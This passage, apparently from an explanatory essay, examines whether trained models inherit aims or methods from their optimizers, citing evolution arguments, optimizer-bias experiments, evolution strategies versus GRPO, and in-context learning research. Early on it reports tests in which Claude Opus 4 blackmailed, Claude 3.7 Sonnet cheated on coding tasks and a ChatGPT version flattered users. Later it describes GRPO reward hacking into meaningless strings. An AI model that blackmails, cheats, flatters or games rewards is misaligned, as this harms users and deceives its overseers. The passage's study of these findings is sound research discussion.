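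We can learn little about that from one case. Suppose evolution and gradient descent were two random draws from the same pool of optimization processes, and we began by thinking every rate of mismatch equally likely. After observing one mismatch, we should put the chance of another at 2/3, with a 90% probability that the true rate lies between 22% and 97%. Even this wide range depends on treating the two processes as draws from one pool, an assumption Pope rejects. Adding other animals to the sample wouldn't help much, since they also lack the concept of fitness and come from the same process.

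There are reasons to expect a different rate under gradient descent. The optimist in the dialogue points out that natural selection depends only on which genes spread, whereas developers can specify billions of examples of the output they want. Those examples rule out many goals that sparser feedback would allow, but not goals that fit every example.

Yudkowsky and Soares do list evidence for what they call "alien drives", although Mechanize calls their theory untestable. The evidence includes tests in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of cheating on coding tasks, and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replies that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the list fits human drives better than alien ones. It adds that models behave well in most conversations. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence, because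 training would make a model sound friendly whatever its goals were. The essay answers that, by the same reasoning, one could suspect a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits of planning to poison the office.

Friendly talk is weak evidence about goals, but the comparison with the colleague has some merit. If good behaviour counts for almost nothing and bad behaviour supports the theory, it is hard to see what could count against it. The more modest claim, that a model may learn a goal other than the intended one, can be tested. Researchers have done this by training a model on a task, changing its surroundings and observing which goal it pursues.

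### Why human abilities grew so suddenly

Soares uses the phrase "sharp left turn" for a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general and its earlier good behaviour does not carry over. People who expect one often cite the speed of human progress. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that sudden human progress had a cause that does not apply to AI. The essay won first prize in a 2023 contest run by Open Philanthropy.

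In Pope's account, an animal learns throughout its life but passes on only its genes, not what it has learned. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one change to the mix of genes in that time. If culture preserves one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it keeps the equivalent of about 120,000 updates, so it advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Brains had been improving gradually, and human abilities jumped when people became able to pass on what they had learned.

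The calculation assumes that one brain update is worth one generation of selection, and nobody has measured the fraction that culture preserves. But the general conclusion can hold despite a large error, since culture would still be about 120 times faster than evolution if it kept only one part in ten million. A bigger problem is that *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 6,000. One commenter concluded that passing on knowledge was necessary for modern society but not sufficient.

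*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they put most of their computation into one large training run instead of training millions of small models and deleting what each has learned. To repeat the human jump in abilities, they would have to create an inner learner whose objective did not include human values, give it about a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. The paper notes that one well-known method with an inner and an outer loop used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner loop, and that later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop's computation and got about the same performance.

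One commenter asked whether the long chains of reasoning in newer models now meet Pope's conditions. Another replied that training can adjust a model based on the reasoning itself, whereas natural selection can't pass an animal's experiences to its offspring through its genes. The model also keeps its weights from one chain to the next, and with them whatever it has learned about human values.

### Other explanations of the human jump

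The AI researcher Jan Kulveit thinks Pope has the biology wrong. Animals pass on a lot without genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams to later generations. Mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it, make up about 10% of the neurons in two areas of the monkey brain. Kulveit considers this a large investment in learning by imitation, and argues that if passing on more knowledge had been so valuable, evolution should have exploited these channels long before humans appeared.

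Kulveit suggests that culture was the decisive change. Ideas and practices can spread from brain to brain, vary, and succeed or fail, so culture amounts to a second evolutionary search, much faster than genetic evolution. This search may have started when our ancestors came across something specific, such as symbolic language. To show how abrupt this could be, Kulveit imagines a world in which our ancestors could cast a powerful spell by repeating one 128-bit string. They might have had plenty of capacity to pass on the string long before anyone found it.

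One critic answered that animals can't pass on much general knowledge about the world without symbolic language, so Pope's barrier was real. Kulveit replied that symbolic language is the kind of discovery that could cause a sudden jump. Kulveit also thinks AI may still have similar waste to eliminate, since GPT-4 kept nothing from one conversation to the next.

Pope concluded that if we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, then evolution is no evidence about how suddenly AI will improve. Kulveit's reply casts doubt on whether we understand the cause, but doesn't establish another explanation. Mowshowitz objects to the inference itself, arguing that we would surely be less worried about AI if civilization had taken millions of years of steady progress and people had consciously pursued their genetic fitness, so what did happen must be some evidence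 that we should worry more.

Pope answered in terms of probability. Suppose we initially think it 50% likely that some general feature of optimization causes sudden jumps, and that such a feature would have made the human jump certain. If the jump would have had only a 10% chance without the feature, observing the jump raises the feature's probability to 91%. If the lack of cultural transmission would have made the jump certain anyway, the probability stays at 50%. Pope holds the second view and considers Mowshowitz's alternative history almost impossible.

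Someone undecided between Pope and Kulveit would reach an intermediate conclusion. If there is a 50% chance that Pope's explanation is right, and the jump would otherwise have had a 10% chance, then the probability of the jump without a general feature is 55%. Observing the jump then raises the probability of the general feature from 50% to about 65%. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that evolution can be evidence for sudden jumps without being strong evidence.

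Pope allows that AI could progress very rapidly if AI systems do AI research or seek out their own training data. Pope expects either to produce a smaller jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly release a learner many thousands of times faster than anything before it. Mowshowitz considers both close equivalents of culture, in which people work out how to teach others and create teaching material. Mowshowitz argues that progress might well accelerate by orders of magnitude if many copies of an AI could do a human researcher's work at machine speed. To find out who is right, we need to measure how much AI systems speed up AI research, which we can't infer from the human past.

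## Experiments that change the optimizer and keep the task

Researchers can train the same neural network twice on the same data, changing only the update rule, and compare the results. Nobody can rerun human evolution this way. The comparison measures inductive bias, which people arguing about a model's goals have mostly had to guess.

### A problem with many right answers

Suppose a model has two inputs, multiplies them by the weights w₁ and w₂, and adds the results. The training data is one example, in which the input (1, 2) should give 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it exactly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). Training starts with both weights at zero, and the loss is

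L = (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)²

The slope for w₂ is always twice the slope for w₁, because w₂'s input is twice as large. Gradient descent therefore moves w₂ twice as far as w₁ at every step and stops at (1, 2). Sign descent moves every weight by the same small amount and uses the slope only to choose the direction. It keeps the two weights equal, so it stops at (5/3, 5/3). Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* that Adam becomes sign descent if we remove its running averages of past gradients.

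Both models now have a loss of zero. But for the new input (1, 0), one outputs 1 and the other outputs about 1.67, and the training example doesn't determine which is right.

Each solution is the smallest by a different measure. Of all the weights that fit, (1, 2) has the smallest sum of squares, while (5/3, 5/3) has the lowest maximum weight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that when a linear problem has more weights than the data can determine, the optimizer often reaches the solution that is smallest by a measure specific to that optimizer. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) reports a similar proof that Adam's bias in a simple linear classifier resembles that of sign descent. It adds that most such proofs assume every step uses all the training data, and that small random batches can produce a different bias.

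More data can remove the difference. If a second example maps (1, 0) to 1, only the weights (1, 2) fit both examples, and both optimizers reach them. Inductive bias matters when several solutions fit the data, as in the mazes where every door was red.

### Small networks that recognize digits

Early comparisons of optimizers mostly measured accuracy. Wilson and colleagues (2017) observed that adaptive methods such as Adam often lower the loss faster than SGD but can do worse on new data. In later results, the ranking depended on the network. When Ruan and colleagues tested image classifiers on blurred and otherwise damaged pictures, SGD did better than Adam in a convolutional network, an older design for images, but worse in a transformer, the design behind language models.

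Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that optimizers also affect properties that an ordinary test score can miss. They trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The networks learned three tasks in a row, each with the images' pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. They started from identical weights and were trained with SGD, AdamW (a variant of Adam) or Shampoo, which also takes account of how changing one weight affects the slope for another. After the last task, the Shampoo networks had the best average accuracy across the three tasks, because they had forgotten less of the earlier ones.

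Their activations also had a lower effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which activations vary. The effective rank is 2 if activations vary equally in two directions, and about 1.4 if 90% of the variation is in one of the two. Pascanu and colleagues think a network that stores a task in fewer directions has more room for the next task.

In another test, a network learned the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate did not help. With Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

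Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to methodological contributions. One of them is a rule that favours sparse solutions, in which most weights are near zero. It multiplies each weight's update by a power of the weight's current size, so small weights hardly move. On the two-weight model, the simplest version of this rule, starting from (0.01, 0.01) and taking very small steps, ends at about (0.16, 2.42). This solution fits the example as exactly as the others do but relies almost entirely on the second input. For the input (1, 0), it outputs 0.16.

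The idea came from earlier work that produced sparse networks by rewriting the weights instead of the update rule. The same bias toward sparsity can therefore come from the optimizer or the network's design, which makes it harder to say which properties of a trained model come from its optimizer.

Yu and Morozov (2026) compared SGD with L-BFGS, a method that estimates the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*. They trained four kinds of small network on MNIST from 75 random starting points with each optimizer, and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. When they stopped training at the lowest test loss, the two methods did about equally well on new images. But the L-BFGS solutions were farther apart than the SGD solutions, and the loss rose higher along the easiest paths found between them.

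The comparison of SGD with L-BFGS changed the batch size as well as the optimizer, since SGD used random batches of 64 images and L-BFGS used the whole training set. Distance between weights is also weak evidence of different behaviour, because distant weights can give identical outputs, as in the network that outputs u × v × x. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Models trained with different optimizers to forecast financial time series had statistically indistinguishable test losses but learned different functions.

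### Muon and Adam

Developers have trained some recent large language models, including DeepSeek-V4, with an optimizer called Muon, which treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. The gradient for that matrix is a sum of separate patterns of change, some much stronger than others. If one pattern is 100 times as strong as another, a step of gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far along the stronger one, while a step of Muon moves them equally far along every pattern.

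Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that this speed has a drawback. Gradient descent tends to learn strong patterns before weaker ones, so it reaches simple solutions before complicated ones. Muon learns strong and weak patterns together and loses this bias towards simplicity.

One experiment compared SGD with a simplified version of Muon on a task with seven input channels and seven output channels. Each input channel had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to turn each number into the same set of values whichever channels it used. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output channels, and both networks fitted those perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave the right outputs for the other 35 pairings, so it had found the rule that all the channels shared. The network trained with simplified Muon did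 poorly on them because it had memorized each pairing separately.

Another of their experiments resembles the red-door mazes. They added a bright pixel to each training image of a digit, and the pixel's position identified the digit. They then tested the networks on images where the shape and the pixel disagreed. The network trained with SGD followed the shape more often than the pixel, and the network trained with Muon did the opposite. The optimizer therefore affected which of two reliable cues the network learned to use. However, on digits without the pixel, SGD did better only when the training pixel had been fairly dim. When it was brighter, it became the strongest pattern in the data, and Muon did better. So we can't predict from the optimizer alone which cue a network will learn.

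In language models, the evidence on Muon is more favourable but harder to interpret. Ruan and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model, with Muon and Adam on equal budgets. The Muon models were better at predicting text with typing errors and performed better after further training on instructions. In the 124-million-weight version, the average effective rank of the activations was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. Ruan and colleagues regard a high effective rank as a sign of richer features, whereas Pascanu and colleagues regarded a low one as protection against forgetting. We therefore can't judge whether an optimizer's effect on this measure is an improvement without knowing what we want the model to do.

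Muon also trains faster than Adam, so the Muon model may just be better trained on an equal budget. We have to compare models at the same loss to separate an optimizer's bias from its speed. Ruan and colleagues prove that at any given loss, a model trained with Muon separates the right answer from the wrong ones by a wider average margin than one trained with Adam. Their proof covers only an idealized model with one layer.

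Larger models give a less clear result. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compared two 130-million-weight language models, one trained with Muon and one with AdamW, whose losses differed by only 0.017. The Muon model scored higher on four of seven tests and the AdamW model on the other three, with mean accuracies 0.3 percentage points apart. This is weak evidence that the two are alike, because models of that size score close to chance on several of the tests. *Nexus* (2026) reports that training can improve a model's generalization to later tasks while its pretraining loss stays the same, so two models with equal losses may not perform equally well on those tasks.

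*Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) constructs a simple theoretical model in which gradient descent, Adam and Muon make different updates but provably generalize in the same relative way across a set of test points. Different update rules therefore need not produce different generalization, even when many solutions fit the training data.

Two papers from May 2026 found that the optimizer used in pretraining affects fine-tuning, a later stage of training. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) found that switching from Adam to Muon for fine-tuning makes the results worse. The switch disrupts what the model learned in pretraining, and larger updates disrupt more. LoRA, a method that restricts how the weights can change, reduced the problem. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found that models forget less when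 they are fine-tuned with the same optimizer used in pretraining. Liu, Wang and Zhang explain that each optimizer affects the size and structure of a model's activations, so the kinds of update that are safe afterwards differ. The choice of pretraining optimizer can therefore matter to whoever trains the model next, even if someone who only uses the model would never notice.

### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

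SGD, Adam and Muon all use gradients. Evolution strategies (ES) do not, so they provide the closest test so far of whether a language model turns out differently when random variation and selection replace gradient descent. In the version that most recent studies use, each step works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the model, often 30, and add different random noise to all the weights of each copy.
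2. Score every copy on the task, and rescale the scores so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Move the original model's weights by w ← w + (α/N) Σ zᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is the noise in copy i and zᵢ is its rescaled score.

If there are only two copies and they score 60% and 40%, their rescaled scores are 1 and −1. The weights then move towards the noise in the better copy and away from the noise in the worse one.

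These experiments usually compare against GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several answers to each question from a single model and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then uses the gradient to make the better answers more likely, token by token.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to use ES to adjust all the weights of language models with billions of weights. Their main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. ES beat GRPO and an older RL method on all seven models they tried. ES raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the better GRPO setting raised it to 32.5%. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, learned almost nothing from RL but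 reached 14.4% with ES.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same ES code but got a different ranking. GRPO scored higher in seven of their eight comparisons, usually by less than five percentage points. Two of the models also appear in the earlier study, so we can compare their Countdown scores directly.

| Model | Qiu and colleagues: ES | Qiu and colleagues: best GRPO | Abdi and colleagues: ES | Abdi and colleagues: GRPO |
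|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, the two groups report similar results for ES but very different results for GRPO. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO code, the settings or the evaluation could explain the GRPO discrepancy. Some of the advantage Qiu and colleagues found for ES may come from how they ran GRPO, so it would be unwise to treat the gap in accuracy as a property of the two methods.

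### Similar accuracy from very different updates

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, studied a case in which ES and GRPO did about equally well. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. On Countdown, the model scored 75.1% after 100 steps of ES and 74.5% with GRPO. Yet ES had moved the weights 87 times as far, and the two updates were almost exactly perpendicular.

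Most of that distance was random drift. Suppose a change to some weight makes no difference to the reward. The scores then carry no information about it, but the weighted average of 30 random numbers is still rarely zero, so the weight moves a little anyway. Each step adds a variance of α²/N to every such weight. Over T steps and d weights, the expected squared distance is

α²Td / N

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075, N = 30 and T = 100, with d at about 4 billion. The formula gives a squared distance of 7,500, or a distance of about 87, and they measured 87.3 after the first task. They then trained the model on the other three tasks, for four times as many steps in total. The formula predicts twice the distance, about 173, and they measured 173.0. GRPO had moved the weights by 1.0 after the first task and 1.8 after the fourth.

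We should also expect a right angle between the updates if one of them is mostly noise, because there are so many dimensions. Hoy and colleagues tested models along a straight line between the ES weights and the GRPO weights and found no sharp drop in accuracy, so the two methods had reached distant points on the same plateau.

### Whether large updates cause forgetting

Drift that leaves the new task unaffected may still damage older skills. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tested it repeatedly on HellaSwag, where it must choose a sensible continuation of a text. With ES, HellaSwag accuracy fell by about 10% from its best level and kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off, while with GRPO it stayed stable. The ES update was about 1,000 times as large as the GRPO update and changed far more of the weights, and they attributed the forgetting to these differences.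 They measured forgetting with only one model, one training task and one test of older skills.

Hoy and colleagues found mixed results. Over four tasks, the ES model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that a large update predicts forgetting. In their four models, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO but mostly preserved performance on tasks outside the training set. They could also undo most of the weight changes, starting with the smallest, before accuracy on the trained task clearly fell, so much of the movement had little to do with what the model had learned. They think the model in the January study forgot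 because it had overfitted its 200 training examples.

Overfitting is a plausible explanation, but the comparison can't establish it, because the training tasks and the tests of older skills also differed. Ba and colleagues' models also learned less from ES. On the school mathematics problems used for training, one Qwen model went from 70.3% to 73.2% with ES and to 78.1% with GRPO, and a larger one got slightly worse with ES. Old skills are easier to preserve when training changes the model's behaviour less. Ba and colleagues' result still counts against using distance alone as a measure of damage, since a model can move a long way in directions that hardly affect its outputs. Hoy and colleagues agree that most of the movement is in such directions, but expect it to harm general abilities once it goes far enough.

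### More varied answers and less reward hacking

The two methods also differ in how varied the trained model's answers are. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% for any k. A model with a 40% chance of solving each problem scores only 40% with one attempt but almost 100% with 32.

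Ba and colleagues found that GRPO usually raised accuracy on a single attempt more than ES did, but often lowered pass@k. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the GRPO model did worse than the untrained one at both 16 and 32 attempts. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, average pass@32 was 78.6% before training, 77.0% after GRPO and 80.4% after ES. Some of their tests are multiple choice, where a model can raise pass@32 by guessing differently each time. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result that such guessing can't explain, because it used mathematics problems, with models of up to 32 billion weights. In its tests on school mathematics, ES typically matched RL at two attempts and was ahead with more.

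Qiu and colleagues also compared ES and GRPO on a reward that was easy to exploit. They trained a model to give short answers and scored it only on how close its answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. With little or no penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend. A larger penalty prevented it. ES reached similar rewards without any penalty, and Qiu and colleagues saw no reward hacking in its runs.

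They suggest that ES avoids such solutions because it does not optimize quite the same thing. GRPO raises the expected reward of the current model, F(w). ES raises

F_σ(w) = average of F(w + σε) over random noise ε

where σ is the size of the noise. Suppose there is a single weight, and the reward is 1 when it is within 0.01 of zero, 0.8 when it is between 1 and 2, and 0 everywhere else. The best weight for F is zero. If σ = 0.1, however, only about 8% of the noisy copies of a model at zero land in the narrow region, so its average reward is 0.08. A model at 1.5 gets almost the full 0.8. ES therefore favours the broad region, even though its highest reward is lower. If meaningless symbols earn a high reward only for very particular weights, ES will tend to avoid them.

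This complicates every comparison between ES and GRPO, because replacing one with the other changes the objective as well as the update rule. The difference in objective shrinks to zero as σ does. The methods also explore differently. GRPO samples tokens at random, so it can produce a meaningless symbol by chance and then reinforce it, while the noisy models in ES always choose their most likely token. Isolating the effect of using gradients would require training a model by gradient descent on the same averaged reward as ES. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have direct evidence for their explanation.

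### Whether any model took on its optimizer's method or aims

Models trained with ES give more varied answers than those trained with GRPO, but they don't seem to have inherited this variety from ES's method of trying many variations. The original models, trained by gradient descent, already gave varied answers, and ES mostly preserved that property. Ba and colleagues tracked how evenly a model spread its probability over possible tokens, and found that the spread fell substantially under GRPO but changed only modestly under ES.

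If a model inherited its optimizer's method, that method would have to appear in what the model computes during use. For example, a model trained with ES might improve a draft by making random changes and keeping the good ones, and do so more than a model trained with GRPO. The studies of ES compared scores, outputs and weights, and none of them reports a procedure like this. The experiments with Muon have the same limit. SGD learns strong patterns before weak ones during training, but the finished network does not have to process an input in that order.

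Most of these experiments could not have detected an inherited aim, because SGD, Adam and Muon all lower the same loss. If they produce different networks, the difference can't come from the objective. The meaningless answers under GRPO aren't evidence of a desire for reward either, because, by Turner's argument, the update makes rewarded tokens more likely whether or not the model represents the reward.

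An optimizer could still affect a model's aims without passing on any of its own. In the experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, the choice between SGD and Muon affected whether a classifier relied on the digit or the pixel. If agents in the red-door mazes behaved similarly, changing the optimizer could determine whether they went to doors or to red things. A classifier has no aims, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with agents to test this.

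## Networks that go on learning or planning after training stops

We can't determine what procedure a finished network follows from the scores and weights that two optimizers produce. Some researchers have therefore trained networks on tasks that require learning, frozen the weights, and observed how the networks learn afterwards. We can then compare the network directly with the optimizer that trained it on how fast each learns, what each learns first, and what calculation each performs.

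### Learning with frozen weights

A common test is the two-armed bandit. A player repeatedly chooses between two levers, each of which pays out with an unknown probability, and has to balance trying both against pulling the one that looks better. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, a 2018 DeepMind paper, Wang and Kurth-Nelson used RL to train a recurrent network on this problem. A recurrent network carries activations from one step to the next, which gives it a memory. At each step, the network received its previous action and the resulting reward. The probabilities changed with every new problem, so it could not succeed by learning during training which lever was better. The paper also proposes that the brain's dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex in a similar way.

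They then froze the weights and gave the network new bandits. It tried both levers and gradually settled on the better one, taking longer when the two were harder to tell apart. It did about as well as standard algorithms that people had designed for the problem. Since the weights could not change, all this learning took place in the activations.

The network also learned far faster with its weights frozen than it had during training. In one task, the payout probabilities were stable for a while and then fluctuated. The frozen network revised its estimates faster in the unstable periods, as people do, and its effective learning rate was always orders of magnitude above the 0.00005 used in training. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because the training rate scales changes to weights and the effective rate scales changes to an estimate of a lever's value. A task first given to monkeys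 shows the difference in speed more clearly. The network saw two unfamiliar images, one of which earned a reward, and chose between them six times before two new images replaced them. After training, it needed only one trial with each pair to learn which to choose, though only 14 of 50 training runs reached this level.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016) had already described this arrangement as a slow RL algorithm training a fast one. *Learning to reinforcement learn*, from the same year, points out that the learned procedure "can differ starkly" from the algorithm that set the weights. The tasks help determine how it differs. Wang and Kurth-Nelson used the same algorithm to train one network on bandits with two unrelated levers and another on bandits whose two probabilities always added up to 1. In the second case, a failure on one lever was evidence in favour of the other, and the network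 found the better lever sooner.

### Whether the result is surprising

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2020 that nobody who knows the basic theory of RL should be surprised that a trained network can go on learning. When an agent can't see everything that matters, the best policy depends on what the agent has observed so far. An RL algorithm that works will find a policy close to the best one, so a network trained successfully on bandit problems will adapt to each new bandit.

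To illustrate Shah's point, suppose one lever pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%, and at first either is equally likely to be the better one. After one payout from the left lever, the chance that it is the better one is 75%. After a second payout it is 90%, and a failure then brings it back to 75%. Shah accepted that a network that keeps track of this number could be described either as learning which lever is better or as just taking its observations into account.

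Shah objected to the conclusion many readers drew, that trained networks are likely to contain search algorithms. A network can do well on bandit problems by searching or by following a memorized rule, and both methods can produce the same choices. Evan Hubinger agreed that the result gave little information about the network's internal structure.

Others defended the result in several ways:

- One reply found it hard to imagine how the agent in RL² could reliably find its way through new mazes without doing something we would call searching. Shah answered that if "search" is that broad, any generally intelligent policy searches, so the experiment could not change anyone's estimate of how likely that is.
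- Another separated recognizing a task from learning one. A network trained on bandits knows every kind of bandit it will meet and only has to work out which one it is facing. A network that acquired new abilities in use would be more worrying, because its developers might not have tested for them. The reply conceded that the two cases blur into each other.
- A third pointed to evidence that such networks do more than repeat whatever last paid off. Their activations seem to summarize everything in the past that is relevant to the next choice, as the 75% and 90% do in the calculation above.

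Shah's argument describes what a successful network has to do, and Shah acknowledged that RL often fails in practice, as it did in the 36 runs that fell short on the image task. For networks that do succeed, the argument extends to RL the earlier point that training can favour fast learners however slowly it changes the weights.

Some of what a network needs to go on learning or planning after training stops may not have to be trained. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, published in October 2026, froze the recurrent part of its agents and trained only the other parts. The frozen networks still held information over long periods, and the agents performed competitively. The network's design can therefore supply the memory, and the other parts can be trained to use it.

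### Learning in a different order

Even a fast learner trained with SGD might inherit SGD's tendency to learn strong patterns before weak ones. Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, tested this by comparing two networks on the same kinds of problem. One was an ordinary network that SGD trained on a single problem. The other was a recurrent network that had already been trained on many problems and learned each new one with its weights frozen. In the simplest experiment, it had been trained on 80 million regression problems with 20 examples each.

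The frozen network needed roughly a thousandth as many examples as a network trained in the ordinary way. It also learned the parts of each problem almost together, while the ordinarily trained network learned them one after another.

| Task | Comparison | Ordinary training | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Time to learn a pattern 50 times weaker | About 9 times as long | 1.05 times as long |
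| Fitting a wavy curve | Time to learn the fastest of five waves, compared with the slowest | 6.4 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
| Bandit with five situations | Time to learn the last situation, compared with the first | About 400 times as long | 4.3 times as long |

When Rabinowitz trained the same kind of recurrent network on a single regression problem, it learned strong patterns first, like the ordinary network, so the difference did not come from the network's design. Replacing SGD with Adam made no qualitative difference to how the frozen regression network learned.

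The frozen networks behaved much like Bayesian inference, which combines prior knowledge about a kind of problem with the examples seen so far. In a regression problem with two unknown weights and almost no noise, Bayesian inference can usually determine both weights from two examples. Which weight is larger hardly affects this, whereas gradient descent learns the larger weight sooner.

This speed depends on the new problem resembling the old ones. Rabinowitz trained one network only on curves made from the third, fourth and fifth waves. When a new curve contained other waves, the network did not fit them at all, even the low-frequency ones that ordinary training learns first.

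Some of the optimizer's bias did appear partway through training. Networks trained on curves became able to learn slow waves long before fast ones. In linear regression, however, the order was reversed, and half-trained networks were better at learning weak patterns than strong ones. Rabinowitz warns that developers often have to use systems that have not yet reached their best performance, so the order in which a system acquires its abilities can matter even if the fully trained version does not show it.

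### How an attention layer can take a gradient step

Rabinowitz compared how networks learn from the outside. For transformers, researchers have also proposed a specific internal calculation, and it is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose the input contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), in which the first number is an input and the second is the correct output. A query of 3 follows, and the network has to predict its output. One way to do so is to fit a model that outputs w times x, starting from w = 0, with a single step of gradient descent on the loss

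L = ½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

1. At w = 0 the model outputs 0 for both examples, so the slope of the loss is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10.
2. With a step size of 0.2, w becomes 0.2 × 10 = 2.
3. For the query, the model predicts 2 × 3 = 6.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that a transformer layer can reach the same answer without calculating w. The layer uses attention, which combines information from different positions in the input. Attention compares the current position with each of the others to determine how much each one contributes. In the simplified version called linear attention, the comparison is just a multiplication.

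Here the layer multiplies the query by each example's input, giving 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. It multiplies those results by the examples' outputs, giving 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. The sum is 30, and scaling it by 0.2 gives 6. In general, both methods calculate

prediction = η Σ yᵢxᵢ × query

where η is the step size. The layer's own weights contain the instruction to multiply and the value of η, and they stay the same whatever examples arrive.

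### What trained networks do

To test whether training would find this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on regression problems with ten examples each. They compared it with one step of gradient descent at the best step size. The two had the same error and made nearly identical predictions. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the ones the researchers had worked out by hand.

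When the researchers used larger inputs than in training, the errors of the trained layer and gradient descent rose together. In the worked example, 0.2 is the ideal step size, but if the examples were (1, 2) and (3, 6), the same step would take w to 4, and the prediction for 3 would be 12 instead of 6. This shared failure is better evidence of a shared method than correct answers on familiar problems, which any good method would get right.

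A network with several layers can take several gradient steps. With a step size of 0.1, the first layer would take w to 1 and replace the outputs 2 and 4 with the parts not yet explained, 1 and 2. The next layer could then take w to 1.5. Trained networks with several layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. They matched a variant called GD++, which also rescales the inputs at each step. Suppose the squared inputs add up to 9 in one direction and 1 in another. Gradient descent has to keep its steps small enough for the first direction, so it makes slow progress in the second. One GD++ rescaling can reduce the ratio between them from 9 to about 3, which allows faster progress in both.

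These networks were trained on regression problems, so their training directly rewarded learning from examples. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) removed this limitation by training transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence. Each sequence had its own hidden rule, which produced every item from the one before. If the rule is doubling, the sequence 1, 2, 4 contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) from the worked example, and the same gradient step predicts 8 as the next item.

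The first layer of the trained networks copied each item into the position after it, pairing each item with the next. Later layers improved the prediction step by step. The errors of a standard seven-layer transformer closely followed those of a seven-step optimization method, although the researchers had tuned that method for accuracy, not to imitate the transformer.

The pairing also caused mistakes when the researchers gave the trained networks lists of separate examples, such as 1, 2, 2, 4 for (1, 2) and (2, 4). The first layer paired every item with its neighbour, which added a false example, (2, 2). The best fit to all three pairs is w = 1.56 instead of 2. As the networks read more examples, their error rose briefly before it fell, a pattern other researchers had seen in language models.

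### The evidence from language models

In 2022 von Oswald and colleagues suggested that language models learn from their input in a similar way, but they expected their results to explain only part of a complex process. Ordinary language models differ from these networks in important ways. They predict text instead of numbers, and their attention includes a softmax, which turns the results of the comparisons into positive numbers that add up to 1.

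Tests on language models have given the idea much less support. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) compared how LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ordinary text, learns from examples in its input and how it learns from the same examples by gradient descent. The two methods changed the model's outputs differently, and the order of the examples mattered more for one than for the other. The gradient step in the worked example gives 6 whichever pair comes first, but a version of gradient descent that takes a step after each example would depend on the order. The result about order therefore doesn't, on its own, exclude every version of the idea.

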